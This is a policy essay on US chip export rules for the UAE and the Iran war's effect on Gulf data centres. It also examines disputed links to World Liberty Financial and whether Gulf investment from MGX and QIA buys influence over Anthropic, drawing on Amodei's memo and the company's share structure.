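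This kind of limit would keep up with better chips, but it would be hard to enforce. Companies do not publish enough information to establish the world total, and Chinese developers have reasons to hide their own totals. Operators can also switch chips between training models and serving customers, so a data centre could move in and out of the count without any change to its hardware.

Even a well-enforced 10% limit would leave room for an Emirati frontier developer. If ten developers shared the world's training compute equally, each would have 10%. The limit would also apply equally to Microsoft's and G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, because it depends only on location. A separate limit on chips that Emirati companies own or control would address the fear of a new competitor more directly.

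### Building during a war

So few chips have arrived that neither the supporters' hopes nor the critics' fears have been tested much. Before the July 2026 rule, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still "expected" to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

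Slow approvals in Washington caused much of the delay. The war with Iran then added a danger that neither Washington nor Abu Dhabi controls. Data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Just Security reported that month that Amazon's cloud servers in Bahrain and the Emirates had been offline since early March.

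The war also weakens the economic case. Before the war, the Emirates needed about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. Just Security's analysts assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, building in the Emirates becomes less profitable than building in the United States. The assumptions are fairly mild, but they are guesses because the war is not over.

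Companies have not given up on the region. Nvidia said in October that its plans there "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though it sells the chips and would be expected to say so. The campus's planners are reportedly considering spreading it across the country, which would reduce the damage from any one missile but give inspectors more sites to check.

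### The dispute over motive

Critics see another reason for Washington's generosity in the business that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, has done with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

MGX used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to pay for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it takes in and can keep the interest. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

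In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, from company documents and unnamed sources, that a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed four days before Trump's inauguration to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the deal, and $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, according to KION's account of the report. World Liberty's spokesman acknowledged the deal, according to Good Morning America. G42's chief executive and general counsel then joined World Liberty's board, the Senate Democrats write.

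The Democrats' report lists ten decisions that benefited the Emirates, including the chip authorisation of November 2025, and argues that they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went further in July 2026 and called the new export rule "corrupt". But *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* notes that nothing in the rule shows that the dealings influenced it.

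The administration and the company deny any connection. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that any link to chip policy was "100% false", and the White House said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and he has no conflicts of interest. Trump has said he did not know about the investment, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. The White House also says Witkoff has sold his interest in World Liberty and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances, KEYT reported. But having Trump's children manage his assets does not remove the conflict, because the family still profits.

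The timing is suspicious but proves little. Some of the ten decisions have obvious alternative explanations. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule loosened limits for most of the world, and the Commerce Department gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same chip authorisation as G42 on the same day. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain as general policy, because it favoured the Emirates over Saudi Arabia and Israel and singled out MGX for favourable treatment. Even so, Emirati support in the Iran war gave the administration a separate reason to reward the country.

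Testimony and internal records could help settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that he had never discussed the Emirati export rules with World Liberty or the president's family, but did not say whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had. In an August letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), two House Democrats asked Lutnick whether he had discussed the rules with them, whether the White House had requested the change, and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments had agreed to it. Warren's letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reported warnings from his department's staff. In late November the company and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

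## Amodei's 2025 memo and the influence that comes with investment

Critics of the World Liberty deals suspect that Emirati money bought influence over American officials, and Anthropic had to consider whether Gulf money could also buy influence over an AI company. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a Slack message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar.

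### Anthropic's earlier position

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI to dominate other countries and repress their own people. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries, then share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. In April 2025 Anthropic publicly supported the AI Diffusion Rule, two weeks before the Commerce Department dropped it.

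Anthropic was less strict about investors, though CNBC reported in March 2024 that it had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. The question arose when FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling its stake of nearly 8% in Anthropic. The founders reportedly did not plan to object to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. FTX's managers sold about two thirds of the stake for $884 million. A company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million worth, roughly 3% of Anthropic at the time.

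A state-linked Emirati investor already owned part of Anthropic more than a year before the memo, though its shares carried no votes and the money it paid went to FTX's creditors. In 2025, Anthropic planned to start seeking Gulf money itself.

### The argument in the memo

Amodei's reasoning, as WIRED reported it, went roughly like this:

1. The Middle East has an enormous amount of capital, $100 billion or more.
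2. Without access to it, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
3. Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence how the industry develops AI.
4. Anthropic can limit Gulf investors to a narrow, purely financial stake.
5. It should therefore seek their money and refuse any further demands.

Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators". He was not happy about that, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He also thought investors who might join future rounds would gain some "soft power" over the company, and worried that the largest sums might be unavailable without concessions. The plan was to see how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

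Amodei also described a "race to the bottom", in which AI companies gain an advantage by drawing closer to Gulf governments. Anthropic had wanted the US government to stop this by blocking large data centres in the Gulf. Amodei wrote that because this had failed, Anthropic was at a disadvantage against rivals willing to run their largest training projects there, and needed to make up some of the difference in a less objectionable way. Amodei expected the press to call this hypocrisy.

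In the memo, Amodei distinguished between accepting Gulf investment and building large data centres in the Gulf. He thought AI would probably become the most powerful technology in the world, and that authoritarian governments controlling part of its supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. Unlike a sale of shares, a large data centre would put part of that supply chain on a Gulf government's territory.

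### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Gulf funds had the capital. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). But neither fund would put most of its money into one company.

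Both have since invested in Anthropic:

| Date | Financing | Amount | Company valuation | Gulf investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | $91.6 billion to Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | None in the closing announcement |
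| November 2026 | Private share sale | $26 billion | About $1.5 trillion | None |

Anthropic listed QIA among the significant investors in Series F, about six weeks after the memo leaked. MGX was one of several co-leads of Series G, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio*. The article calls QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before that round, which overlooks the Mubadala-linked purchase from FTX. Anthropic also named MGX as a significant investor in Series H (Reddy 2026, *MGX boosts investment in Anthropic with Series H participation*).

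Neither fund appears to have disclosed how much it paid. The best available evidence is Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which reported shortly before Series G closed that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 billion would have bought only about 0.26% of Anthropic at that round's valuation. American rules require a company's listing document to name only its directors, executives and owners of more than 5% of a class of voting stock, so an investor with a stake this small could go unnamed.

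Most of Anthropic's money came from outside the Gulf. It raised about $226 billion across the five financings, so even $10 billion from Gulf funds would have been less than 5% of the total. Google alone committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the buyers in the private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Demand for the public shares was also strong. Anthropic enlarged the offering by about 19% and then sold the shares above its target price range, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

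Before it went public, Anthropic had spent little of the money it had raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's listing document, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have needed Gulf money to stay at the frontier.

Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when investors had last valued the company at $61.5 billion. Unspent cash is also useful, because it reassures suppliers that a customer can honour long contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. A company with bills that large may want every investor it can find. But Amodei claimed that Anthropic would find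 it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, and so far the evidence is against that.

### Whether being at the frontier serves safety

Amodei's argument also assumes that Anthropic does more good as a leading developer than as a smaller one. This is plausible because safety researchers at a leading company can study the most capable models before anyone else, and officials and competitors have more reason to listen to such a company. If Anthropic fell behind, developers that cared less about safety might set the industry's standards.

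Despite its position at the frontier, Anthropic did not win the argument over the Gulf. Washington approved the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and in July 2026 it eased chip exports there and left Anthropic off its list of approved American companies.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing document as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will adopt broader limits on the pace of AI development only if the whole industry does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. More capital for Anthropic might therefore mean both more safety research and faster AI progress.

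### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic set out its rules of control in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Several classes of shares divide profits from votes:

| Holder | Control | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | None from its shares |
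| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None from this share |
| Class A shareholders, including the public | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Class N shareholders, mainly business partners | Generally no votes | Yes |

No Gulf fund could outvote the founders under these rules. An amended filing projects that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If all the other shares carried votes, a fund with 1% of the company would have about 0.7% of the votes on general matters. It would have no say over the directors the trust elects.

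This supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic could keep an investor's formal rights narrow. However, the structure limits shareholders' power more than the founders'. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. If the founders decided to give a Gulf investor something in return for money, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them. An investor seeking influence would need to persuade only a few people, including Amodei.

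### How an investor without votes can have influence

An investor can influence a company through the prospect of further investment. Suppose a fund supplied $3 billion of a $30 billion round, and executives hope it will supply $10 billion in the next. Even if the fund asks for nothing, they may soften a speech or leave a recommendation out of a policy paper because they think criticising Emirati data centres would annoy its owners. Amodei described much the same problem when he wrote about the soft power investors gain from the prospect of future rounds.

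A fund's influence over a company depends on how easily the company could replace the fund's money. Anthropic had many willing investors in 2026, so one Gulf fund's refusal to invest would have done it little harm. Its stock market listing reduces such influence further, since it can now sell shares to thousands of buyers. But Anthropic can also no longer choose its shareholders, as it did when it ruled out Saudi Arabia, because anyone can buy its public shares.

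Investors also get access to the company, and large ones can often meet executives and see financial information. A good relationship in one deal makes the next easier to discuss. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's listing came as an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. This is not improper, but it shows why a government might value a stake for more than its returns.

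MGX does not fit neatly into the category of purely financial investor, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both it and G42. A contract can limit MGX's rights as a shareholder, but it cannot stop him from raising G42's interests when he discusses MGX's investment. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic refused a request, MGX could put its next investment into a competitor. However, an investor in all three companies has less reason to care which one does best.

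MGX's public explanation for investing in Series H reveals little. MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as more compute and new products (The National, 2026). This closely follows Anthropic's own description of how it would use the money.

Anthropic's American cloud partners have much more leverage over it than a Gulf fund that supplies only money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute and sell its models to their own customers, so any of them could hurt it by withholding either, without casting a shareholder vote. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. In its filing, Anthropic described the three companies as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

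There appears to be no documented case of a Gulf investor changing an AI company's decision on safety or policy. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because the investments are recent and outsiders would struggle to detect a recommendation that executives chose not to make.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei warned that governments of less democratic countries could seize large data centres on their territory and use the AI inside. QIA was already an Anthropic shareholder. The warning evidently did not deter MGX, which co-led Anthropic's next funding round a few weeks later.

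Amodei also wrote in the essay that this worried him less than China, which develops frontier AI itself, and called it a risk to keep in mind. That sounds milder than the memo, in which he described Anthropic's campaign against large Gulf data centres as vociferous. A critic could attribute the change in tone to the investors' soft power, though no public evidence connects the two. Amodei was comparing the Gulf with China, which is reasonable, and Washington had already approved the campus by then.

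### The charge of inconsistency

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude, which draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Critics objected that Anthropic had presented itself as more careful than its rivals and warned about authoritarian governments, then sought investment from two of them.

Amodei replied that a company can consistently want a rule against something and still do it if the rule fails and everyone else goes ahead. This is often reasonable. A person who supports higher taxes does not have to send the government extra money while everyone else pays the old rate. But by itself the argument would justify too much, since Anthropic could also have used it to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi after OpenAI agreed to one there. Amodei's position depends on the further claim that selling shares is much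 less dangerous than building data centres there.

That claim is plausible, since a shareholder cannot seize chips or run a model. Profits from the shares could help pay for a Gulf data centre, but would probably cover only a small part of it. If MGX put $500 million into Series G, its stake would have been worth a little under $2 billion at the listing price, while a gigawatt campus costs tens of billions.

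The refusal of Saudi money is harder to explain. The FTX shares carried no votes, yet Anthropic reportedly treated Saudi ownership of them as a national security problem. If a purely financial stake was too risky then, it is unclear why similar stakes were acceptable in 2025. Anthropic may have seen Saudi Arabia as a special case, and it did not say in 2025 whether it would now accept Saudi money. But the memo mainly argued that Anthropic needed the capital, and a greater need for money does not reduce the security risk of taking it from a particular source.

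### Whether Gulf money speeds up the race

Another objection is that more money lets frontier companies buy more chips and train larger models sooner, and encourages their competitors to raise more. If even the company that warned about Gulf influence takes Gulf money, others will find it easier to justify doing the same.

In Anthropic's defence, refusing Gulf money would probably not have kept it out of AI. MGX was already investing in OpenAI and xAI, and could have given them more. If the total stays about the same, it may be better for a company that cares more about safety to get some of it.

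This defence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument that Gulf capital would make a large difference. If Anthropic needed the money to keep up, taking it added a strong competitor to the race. If the money made little difference, it did not speed up the race much, but Anthropic also had less reason to accept the drawbacks. The funding figures suggest that both the effect on the race and the benefit to Anthropic were small.

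### OpenAI's closer ties

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in accepting Gulf investment. MGX joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round and was one of the first investors in the American Stargate venture. According to Inc. Arabia, MGX also bought shares in October 2025, when current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. The proceeds went to the employees, but the purchase increased MGX's stake in OpenAI.

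OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE, which gives the Emirates leverage over it that they lack over Anthropic. If OpenAI and the Emirates fell out, MGX could decline to invest again, and Emirati authorities could obstruct a site that OpenAI was counting on. A financial investor unhappy with Anthropic could sell its shares or decline to buy more, but Anthropic would keep the money it had already received.
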